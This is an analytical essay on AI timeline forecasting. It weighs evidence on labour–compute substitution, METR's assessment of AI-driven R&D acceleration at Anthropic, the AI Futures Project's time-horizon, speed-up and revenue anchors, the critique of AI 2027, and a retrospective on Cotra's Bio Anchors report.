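One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) at 2.58, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, which means that labour and compute are good substitutes and that adding labour can raise research output without limit, even if compute stays fixed.

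The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models. These experiments cost more as the models grow, and their price has risen faster than wages. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

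The choice between the two versions depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Someone who expects an explosion can argue that better researchers need less compute because they design and select experiments more carefully. A sceptic can reply that researchers eventually have to test ideas at full scale, because some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one.

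We can't settle this from the data, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the data can't show companies replacing experiments with people or the reverse. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why it fits so well. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

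The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. When they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the new value is below 1, where there is a limit, whereas the old one implied none. With a standard error of 0.10, the new value is also compatible with exactly 1. It implies ρ = −0.12, close to the AI Futures Model's median, but the data are too poor for the agreement to mean much.

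Later research has mostly focused on other parts of the problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. It is more confident about diminishing returns, citing estimates that after full automation, research labour would grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli's model of efficiency and capability, discussed earlier, omits experiment compute, so its conditions for an explosion don't account for this bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes experiment compute, along with possible shortages of human labour, data, and compute for training and running models. If several of these constraints matter at once, a single value of ρ for labour and compute won't capture them.

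### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the most direct evidence so far on how much AI speeds up AI research. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October, including results for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Growth on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

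METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

If the speed-up came from labour alone, it constrains ρ. With α = 0.5 and no extra compute, doubling research output takes four times as much labour at ρ = 0, 4.4 times as much at −0.155 and 5.8 times as much at −0.5. At −1, no amount of labour is quite enough. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that the finding rules out the strong bottlenecks that some economists have defended.

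That is reasonable for METR's central estimate, but not for its whole range. Ten times as much labour gives a speed-up of 1.8 at ρ = −1, and even ρ = −2 allows a speed-up of 1.3. A weight on compute below 0.5 would also raise the maximum speed-up.

Distinguishing −0.5 from −0.155 matters more for the forecast but is much harder. It requires knowing whether AI had multiplied Anthropic's research labour by 4.4 or by 5.8, and the available estimates are far too imprecise for that. In informal polls, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR considered very weak evidence.

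In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a personal analysis, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated from this increase that coding agents had raised each researcher's output about 2.5-fold, assuming that coding used to take half of a researcher's time (Kwa, 2026). The true figure could be below 2 if AI writes much longer code for the same purpose, or if people now produce a lot of barely useful code.

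Kwa also derived an elasticity of at least 0.5, but this describes substitution between coding and the rest of a researcher's work, not between labour and compute. At an elasticity of 0.3, an eightfold rise in code would require AI to make coding 114 times faster while researchers spent only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa found implausible. To include compute, Kwa borrowed a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This formula assumes ρ = 0, so it can't be evidence for that value.

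The speed-up may also have other causes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models had a single speed-up of similar size in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have adopted the same technique later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow.

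Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a problem that affects ρ more directly. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. METR's statement about training compute doesn't exclude this, because a company can expand its experiments without growing its training runs any faster. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this extra compute lowers AI's share of the speed-up to below half.

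If labour and experiment compute both doubled relative to their earlier trends, the CES function would give twice the output at every value of ρ, and METR's finding would be no evidence about substitution. Davidson's conclusion relies on the premise that labour growth accelerated and compute growth did not, so whether that premise is true is the main factual question between the two.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments, or any other bottleneck, would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Davidson thinks bottlenecks that arise later are the most plausible kind. Some algorithms may show their advantage only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, and extra researchers can't make up for a lack of scale. Davidson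 now thinks an explosion is more likely than he did before, but still says it could go either way.

Anthropic's records of how much compute its researchers used would help settle the disagreement between Davidson and Tadepalli. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret much of it.

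## Do measurements of current AI systems make better anchors than the brain?

The AI Futures Project thinks current AI systems now give better evidence about the training requirement than the brain does. Its model estimates how far AI is from being able to do one particular job, programming at a leading AI company, and how fast that distance is shrinking, rather than how much computation a mind needs. Some of the improvement over Cotra's method therefore comes from forecasting a milestone closer to what AI can already do.

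The first version of the model, from December 2025, measured the distance in time horizons, which METR publishes. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives AI systems the same tasks. For each system, it fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The AI Futures Project uses the 80% horizon, which is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% success rate. This is shorter than the 50% horizon.

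### From task length to a compute requirement

To get a requirement from these data, the model first estimates the effective compute behind AI systems released at each date. This turns METR's graph of horizon against time into one of horizon against effective compute. The forecaster then decides how long the horizon must be for an Automated Coder, and the model extends the trend to that length to find the effective compute required.

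The rest of the model works much like earlier compute models. In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one of the modellers explained that the time horizon is used only to set the compute requirement, and that biological anchors could set it instead. METR had extended its trend over calendar time. Extending it over effective compute lets the trend slow if spending slows, or speed up if AI accelerates research.

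The forecaster still has to choose the horizon that counts and the shape of the curve. Suppose the 80% horizon is now two hours (an invented figure) and the next doubling takes four months. With 2,000 hours in a working year, the wait is:

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
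| 3 years | 11.6 | 46 months | 28 months |
| 125 years | 17 | 68 months | 33 months |
| Longer than any finite length | unlimited | never | 40 months |

The lengths in the table are plausible. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the required length was three years until early 2026 and one year after that, while Lifland's was about 125 years. A very long requirement is one way to allow for the difference between tidy test tasks and real work, which depends on knowledge nobody has written down. Kokotajlo thinks a shorter requirement is enough because AI only has to handle tasks long enough for its own improvement to stay ahead of the work it needs to do. In a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland said he didn't feel he fully understood this argument.

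Such lengths are also hard to interpret. One commenter asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with as much feedback from a manager as a person gets, or with less. The commenter thought both three years and 125 years were far longer than necessary.

Some forecasters expect time horizons to grow superexponentially, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. The argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, no finite time horizon. A trend with a constant doubling time never reaches an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is possible with finite compute, the doublings must speed up at some point. That seems right, but it doesn't show that they speed up soon enough to affect the date of an Automated Coder. In December 2025, switching to a constant doubling time moved the date in Kokotajlo's model from 2029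 to 2034. If he also assumed that the horizon would keep doubling every four months or so, as it had recently, the date was 2030.

The pace depends on which years the forecaster looks at. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Ten doublings take almost six years at the historical rate and under four at the 2025 rate. Kokotajlo suspected that the recent pace came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which companies could not sustain once reinforcement learning made up most of their training compute.

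By 2026 the measurements were also becoming less precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, and for many of the long ones it had estimated rather than measured how long a person would take.

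The kind of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that, on software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. A forecast that extrapolates a time horizon therefore depends on which type of task and level of reliability the forecaster chose.

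### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

These problems had already come up in an argument about the group's previous model. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. A supporting model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do whatever a company's best programmer does, much faster and more cheaply. In one version of the model, the 80% horizon started at 15 minutes and the first doubling took about 4.5 months. The forecasters assigned a probability of roughly 40–45% to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

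titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to that curve. The author, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, added up the shrinking doubling times:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of its starting value or the length the forecaster requires. Another reader had cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder.

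The model also left out uncertainty about two important inputs. Every simulation started from a 15-minute horizon and made each doubling take 10% less time than the last, though METR's data had wide error bars and the 10% was a guess. At 5% the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15% after 30. The project itself described each doubling as 15% easier in a promotional graph.

To show how little the data constrained the choice of curve, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The write-up of the model's second version presented a curve fitted to scores on a research benchmark, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had set by judgement. titotal did not endorse any curve or propose another model, but agreed with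 METR's decision not to fit anything more complicated than an exponential to so few points. titotal also advised people to make plans that would still work if the forecasts were badly wrong.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The most important was a bug in how the model estimated AI's contribution to research between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder. The faulty version, when run backwards, implied that AI had been slowing research down a few years earlier. Fixing the bug delayed the median by about nine months. After all the corrections, including some from a second critic, Lifland's median in the time-horizon version moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A revised version also let the 10% vary between simulations.

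The modellers defended the curve itself and said they should have given superexponential growth more weight. Their answer to the nanosecond test was also reasonable. If doublings get easier as AI gets more capable, an AI with a much shorter horizon should start with a much longer doubling time, so changing one number without the other contradicts the model. This answer doesn't address titotal's two curves, and the modellers agreed that many lines fit the data.

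Their broader defence was that people have to make decisions that depend on timelines, such as whether to spend years at law school, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. That is a good reason to publish a model, but the 55% still depended on choosing one curve when others fit the data almost equally well.

### How the forecast moved

The December 2025 model replaced the one titotal had criticised. With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth in both models, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

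| Change in the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included as an input | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

If the old model uses a constant doubling time instead, the difference is 3.25 years, so the group describes the shift as three to five years. Only about 0.6 years of it came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from rethinking how AI speeds up research. In the old model, for example, the modellers had unknowingly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, even though new ideas get harder to find.

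The new model gave only a 9% chance of a superhuman coder by the old model's median date, which the old model had by definition given 50%. The same group made both estimates, eight months apart, with little new evidence in between, so the gap gives a rough idea of how much uncertainty the published ranges leave out. A simulation that draws its inputs at random shows how the date varies if the equations are right, but not how likely the equations are to be wrong. Lifland tries to allow for this by adding time to the model's answer, which assumes that undiscovered mistakes usually make a forecast too early. That was true of the mistakes found in 2025 but may not be true of the next ones.

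The forecasts moved earlier again within months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time, much of the change came from new data. METR had released an improved version of its measurements, and new models had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo therefore shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland his to 4.5.

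Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, this brings the date forward by about six months, and by less if growth is superexponential. The cut is a judgement about what the measurement means, so better measurements of the horizon would not have settled it.

More data may not narrow the range either. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of evidence should reduce the uncertainty. The project replied that on average it should, but that evidence for a later date might make the forecasters less confident, because the probability would spread over more years.

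### Programmers' speed-up as an anchor

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as an anchor, mainly because nobody knew how long a horizon to require or how sharply the curve would bend. They added two alternatives and put the most weight on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo had already said in December that this would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed.

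A speed-up of 2 means that programmers do their work twice as fast with AI as without it. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the speed-up minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((speed-up required − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

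| Input changed | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Speed-up now is 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Speed-up now is 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | 34 months | June 2029 |
| Speed-up required is 10 | 16 months | December 2027 |
| Speed-up required is 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

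All of these are plausible except perhaps the eight-month doubling time, which is an invented slow case. METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study of programmers, but thought this was an underestimate because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. At 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait is almost four years. The figure of 4 comes from an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026, and 32 is the threshold that the full AI Futures Model implies.

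This method is much less sensitive to its threshold than the time-horizon method. If the required speed-up minus 1 is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time, or five months. Even a required speed-up of 100 gives a wait of only 33 months. By contrast, the time horizons the forecasters considered differ by a factor of more than 100.

The doubling time is the weak point. Anthropic's surveys gave a speed-up of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 the following April, so the speed-up minus 1 grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling every two months. The second survey was about an unusually strong model, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. The surveys are also not quite comparable, because the first covered heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and reported a median, while the second reported a geometric mean.

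People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR found in an earlier study. If staff always report twice the true gain, the measured doubling time is still right and the forecast is too early by only one doubling, or five months. If they exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive, part of the measured growth isn't real. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months instead of 3.5 partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

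The full model uses the same information less directly. The forecaster enters today's speed-up and doubling time, and the model's equations for combining human and AI programmers determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The trend is nearly exponential while AI is far from handling every coding task, and the doubling time shortens as AI gets close.

### Company revenue as an anchor

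The other new anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. Unlike the simple extrapolation to the size of the world economy, this method links revenue to capability. The AI Futures Project found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index. The forecaster guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, and the model converts that revenue into a level of capability.

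In August 2026 the best models were gaining about 15 points a year, so the historical relationship implied tenfold revenue growth a year. Anthropic's revenue had grown that fast for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used median rates of fivefold to sevenfold. If the guess about the required revenue is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by 12 months at tenfold growth and 17 months at fivefold growth.

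Revenue is easier to measure than programmers' productivity, and customers have little reason to pay for ability that exists only on benchmarks. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how a company divides its compute between serving customers and training new models. A company might also keep its best programming system for its own researchers, and then its revenue would be a poor measure of how close it was to automating their work.

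### Do three similar dates make the forecast stronger?

The three anchors gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out the dates in his head. The group acknowledged they might still have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the simple speed-up model's results before he set his speed-up parameters.

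The three methods are only partly independent because they share projections of compute, staff and algorithmic progress, so an error in any of these would move all three dates together. Each method also needs a threshold that nobody has observed, and the people who chose the thresholds had published their expected dates a few months earlier. For the time-horizon method, changing the threshold within the range they considered can move the date by more than two years, so forecasters could choose thresholds that make the methods agree without noticing they had done so.

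Still, bias could have only a limited effect here. Getting a date of 2035 from the simple speed-up model with Kokotajlo's other inputs would require a doubling time of about two years, which is hard to reconcile with what companies were reporting. The agreement is therefore evidence against dates far in the future, but it does little to distinguish 2027 from 2029. In a stronger test, different people would choose each threshold without knowing the others' answers.

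### The revision of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues revised their August forecasts less than three months later. METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. From this, they inferred that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which put events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

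The largest part of the delay in the December model came from assuming that AI would help less with research before it fully automated coding. METR's finding suggested that AI was already helping more than the group had expected. The 2025 model's bug and its omission of diminishing returns were still errors, but correcting them moved the forecast away from the date the group now expects.

Other forecasters had underestimated the change too. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Kokotajlo's August forecast might have been better if he had trusted the 3.5-month doubling time he had calculated from the surveys, which gives a date of November 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worries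 that some people are overreacting, since small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot.

Some evidence points the other way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses data from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies. Time horizons on these messier tasks were much shorter than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predict. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October.

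A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would be easy to correct for. If real horizons were always an eighth as long, the forecaster would add three doublings, or one year at four months each. A widening gap is more serious because the benchmark would then overstate the pace as well as the level. If horizons on real work doubled only half as often, every waiting time in the exponential column of the first table would double. Four months of data is too little to establish such a trend, and Anthropic, the company whose acceleration prompted the November revision, has not published comparable figures.

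## What does grounding in measurable quantities gain, judged by the record?

Modellers claim three advantages for forecasts built on measured quantities. Anyone can check the inputs before the outcome is known. When two forecasters disagree, they can identify which input causes the disagreement. Forecasters can also use a model to estimate the effect of a change, such as how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay advanced AI. The forecasts of Cotra (2020) and Davidson (2023) are now old enough to test the first two claims.

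### Scoring the inputs

In his February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared the growth rates both forecasters used with later measurements. He found that they came close on spending and chip prices, left out the length of training runs, and greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. The table compares Cotra's inputs with the measured values.

| Input | Cotra's forecast | Record |
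|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then 1.3- to 1.4-fold growth a year | Hundreds of millions of dollars by mid-2026, after about twofold growth a year since 2023 |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold growth a year | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Length of training runs | No growth | 1.4-fold a year since 2020 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 1.3-fold growth a year | About threefold |
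| Compute in the largest run of 2025 | 4×10²⁶ FLOP | 5×10²⁶ FLOP |

The last forecast, 4×10²⁶ FLOP, follows from Cotra's budget of $1 billion and her 2025 price of 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Few people in 2020 would have guessed a number that close, though two offsetting errors helped. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the costliest run at hundreds of millions of dollars, so Cotra expected developers to spend more than they did and to get less compute for each dollar.

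The big error was in algorithms, which Alexander says improved by 200% a year (threefold) instead of 30%. Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time and an older study of six fields, which suggested 13 to 36 months. She assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown found, but this explains less than a third of the error. Their rate would have given about 1.7-fold growth a year, still well short of threefold. Their paper also had some evidence for a faster rate, since its machine translation result implied a fourfold gain a year, though that result covered one task over three years.

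Large training runs have also begun to test the anchors, since each one that fails to produce transformative AI is evidence against the lowest estimates of the compute required. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, Grok 4 used about 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, and Grok 4 did not transform the economy, so Cotra's low weight on that anchor looks right. If physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold, the largest run will pass the next median, 10³¹ FLOP for the short-horizon anchor, in early 2027.

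Cotra's time horizon is the wait for feedback during training, while METR's is the length of task an AI can complete. Alexander confuses the two when he considers the short-horizon anchor already refuted because AI can now do tasks that take people hours and still isn't AGI. Language models have learned to do long tasks even though they get feedback on every word in training, so the length of those tasks is little evidence about which of Cotra's anchors is right.

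### Why the sources give different growth rates

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Other sources put the forecast at about 2.5-fold and actual growth at 12-fold or more.

The lower forecast is easy to reconstruct. From 2025, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year both in Cotra's model, which combines spending, prices and algorithms, and in the original online version of Davidson's. The figure of 3.6 is harder to explain. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, physical compute would have to grow 2.8-fold a year, and neither model assumes that after 2025. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the observed growth in physical compute, so he may have used the wrong number from his table.

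The measured totals differ because they come from different estimates of growth in physical compute. Alexander multiplies 3.6 for physical compute by 3.0 for algorithms to get 10.7. A 2025 re-run of Davidson's model used four- to fivefold growth in physical compute, with the product rounded to about 12. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold growth, which makes the total 15.

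| Growth in effective compute | Years to gain nine OOMs |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 23 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 16 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 8.7 |
| 12-fold a year | 8.3 |
| 15-fold a year | 7.7 |

Choosing a different one of the three measured rates moves the date by about a year, while changing the rate from 2.5 to 3.6 moves it by more than six years. Alexander's figure therefore considerably understates how wrong the original forecasts were.

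### Would correcting the growth rates have given 2030?

Alexander mainly claims that the method was sound and that wrong growth rates made its answer wrong. As evidence he cites the 2025 re-run, which he says gives 2030 when Davidson's model is run with Epoch AI's numbers. But the re-run changed the training requirement as well as the growth rates, and its results include the separate effect of each change.

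| Growth in effective compute | Training requirement | Full automation in Davidson's model | Waiting-time formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year (original) | 10³⁶ FLOP (original) | 2040 | 2047 |
| About 12-fold a year | 10³⁶ FLOP | Late 2034 | 2033 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 2×10³² FLOP | 2032 | 2038 |
| About 12-fold a year | 2×10³² FLOP | Late 2028 | 2029 |

New growth rates alone bring the date forward by about five years, and the new requirement alone brings it forward by eight. The date of 2030 is the re-run's overall mean, after it also considered a more aggressive and a more conservative scenario. (The original date here is 2040, not Davidson's published median of 2043, because the re-run started from the online version's default settings.)

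The last column excludes any help from AI and any surge in investment. In Davidson's model, those two effects shorten the wait by six or seven years at the original growth rate but by almost nothing at the faster rate. This is probably because the wait is already short and because the re-run entered the new growth rates conservatively.

The new requirement came from a judgement about AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The modeller estimated that they had about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. A system that can automate 2.5% therefore needs a little over five more, which gives a requirement of 2×10³² FLOP.

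The 2.5% figure is hard to check. On one METR benchmark, the systems matched what human researchers achieved in about four hours, but nobody has a good way to convert such a result into a share of all research tasks. The modeller thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. The conservative scenario assumed 1%, slower growth in compute and algorithms, and a wider gap of eight orders of magnitude, which raised the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP. It put full automation around 2035 or 2036. Keeping Davidson's anchor and correcting only what had been measured would have given 2034, which is much better than 2040 but still not the date Alexander reports.

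He also says that correcting only Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close. This is roughly true under the simple formula. If algorithms improve threefold a year and her other growth rates stay the same, a developer can afford the median training compute for the medium-horizon anchor in about 2033.

But in her model, algorithmic progress can lower that anchor's requirement only to 3×10³¹ FLOP. Algorithms reach this limit in 2040 at her rate of progress, or in 2026 at threefold a year. Either way, a developer must still be able to afford 3×10³¹ FLOP of physical compute, which happens around 2045 on her forecasts of spending and prices. If the limit is a hard stop, correcting the rate therefore doesn't change this anchor's date. Alexander's claim also requires a correction to the limit itself, which had no data behind it in 2020 and is only now starting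 to be tested, after about three orders of magnitude of progress.

### Tracing a disagreement to its source

Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the safety lab Apollo Research, disagreed with Cotra in 2022 by editing her spreadsheet. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* lists his changes.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
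| Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Doubling time of compute per dollar | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| The model's running cost compared with the brain's | 10 times as much | About a third | A tenth |
| Weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 34% | 56% |
| Weight on the genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% | 4% |
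| Median | About 2052 | About 2036 | About 2032 |

The table shows where the 16-year gap between the first two medians comes from. Cotra's training requirement rises with roughly the 1.8th power of the compute needed to run the model, so Hobbhahn's lower estimate of that compute takes about 2.7 OOMs off each horizon anchor. At her growth rate of 0.39 OOMs a year, this accounts for seven years of the gap. He also assumes faster algorithmic progress and slower hardware progress, which together raise growth only to about 0.46 OOMs a year for the medium-horizon anchor and account for perhaps three more years. Differences in how the two forecasts weight the anchors account for much of the rest.

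Hobbhahn and Cotra could therefore agree on where they differed. Their most important difference was over how much less compute than a brain an AI might need, and no trend could settle that. Hobbhahn argued that people learn from little data and one experience at a time, so a network trained in parallel on more data could need less compute. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the right factor is ten or a third.

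The method worked as its defenders say it should where the input was measurable. Hobbhahn had expected hardware to improve more slowly than Cotra did, and this was the only one of his changes to her forecast that pushed the date later. He withdrew the change because he had measured chips on 32-bit arithmetic, while developers had moved to less precise number formats that chips process much faster. By December 2023 he thought even his aggressive version of the forecast was too slow, and his median was 2030 or earlier.

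### Models that depend on one or two inputs

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report depended mostly on one assumption, that computers would keep getting cheaper, under which developers could eventually afford any amount of compute, even enough to repeat evolution. To show this, nostalgebraist varied the final price of compute in the model. The chance of transformative AI by 2100 was still 34% with no improvement in hardware, and rose to 52% with a nearly thousandfold improvement and 78% with the nearly ten-millionfold improvement that Cotra forecast.

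A later discussion of these figures explained why a small early improvement seems to matter as much as a vast later one. The first step is about three orders of magnitude (OOMs) and adds 18 points, and the second is about four OOMs and adds 26. Each OOM adds roughly six points, as one would expect when a forecaster spreads the requirement over about 20 OOMs.

The model therefore doesn't depend on hardware prices in particular. An input matters in proportion to the orders of magnitude it contributes by a given date. Over the century, cheaper hardware contributes the most. Over the decade to 2030, Cotra expected 1.2 orders of magnitude from hardware and about 1.1 from algorithms, but if algorithms improved threefold a year, they would contribute 4.8. nostalgebraist had noted in passing that the forecast for algorithms was based on very little research, and Alexander concedes that this aside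 turned out to matter more than the main argument about hardware.

Hobbhahn's criticism explains why the published probabilities gave so little warning. Cotra used a wide distribution for the compute requirement but a single fixed path for prices and for algorithmic progress under each anchor, so the spread in her results left out the uncertainty about how fast the inputs would grow. With a gap of nine OOMs and her growth in spending and hardware, the wait is 25 years if algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, 19 years at 1.7-fold, and 13 years at threefold. A model that averaged over all three rates would have put far more probability on the 2030s.

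Alexander agrees, and suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis would have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. It might have, but only if it had tested a wide enough range of halving times. The 13 to 36 months in Cotra's two main sources would have missed the threefold annual rate, which is a halving time of under eight months. To cover that rate, she would also have had to include the result for machine translation.

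### Does the method deserve credit if the date was wrong?

Alexander finds the history of Bio Anchors encouraging because compute did drive progress, effective compute did grow predictably, and a forecaster who changed one or two numbers would have had a prescient result in 2020. He still warns that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project".

A reply on LessWrong, the forum where many of these arguments take place, rejects this. It argues that the purpose of a forecast is accuracy, that Cotra's forecast was inaccurate, and that Yudkowsky, who expected AGI sooner, was right. The reply builds on an earlier comment in which Yudkowsky complained that readers trust a 169-page report over a dialogue because the report looks more like serious work.

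The reply's more substantial argument is about rough estimates in general. If someone multiplies five guesses and each is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the product will typically be off by less than a factor of five. This is why rough estimates often work. But if one of the guesses has no connection to reality, the product doesn't either, and averaging it with other guesses doesn't help. The reply argues that the evolution anchor is such a guess. It also argues that we shouldn't be reassured that the extreme anchors cancel out, because a method that produced two absurd numbers may have produced the sensible-looking ones in the same way.

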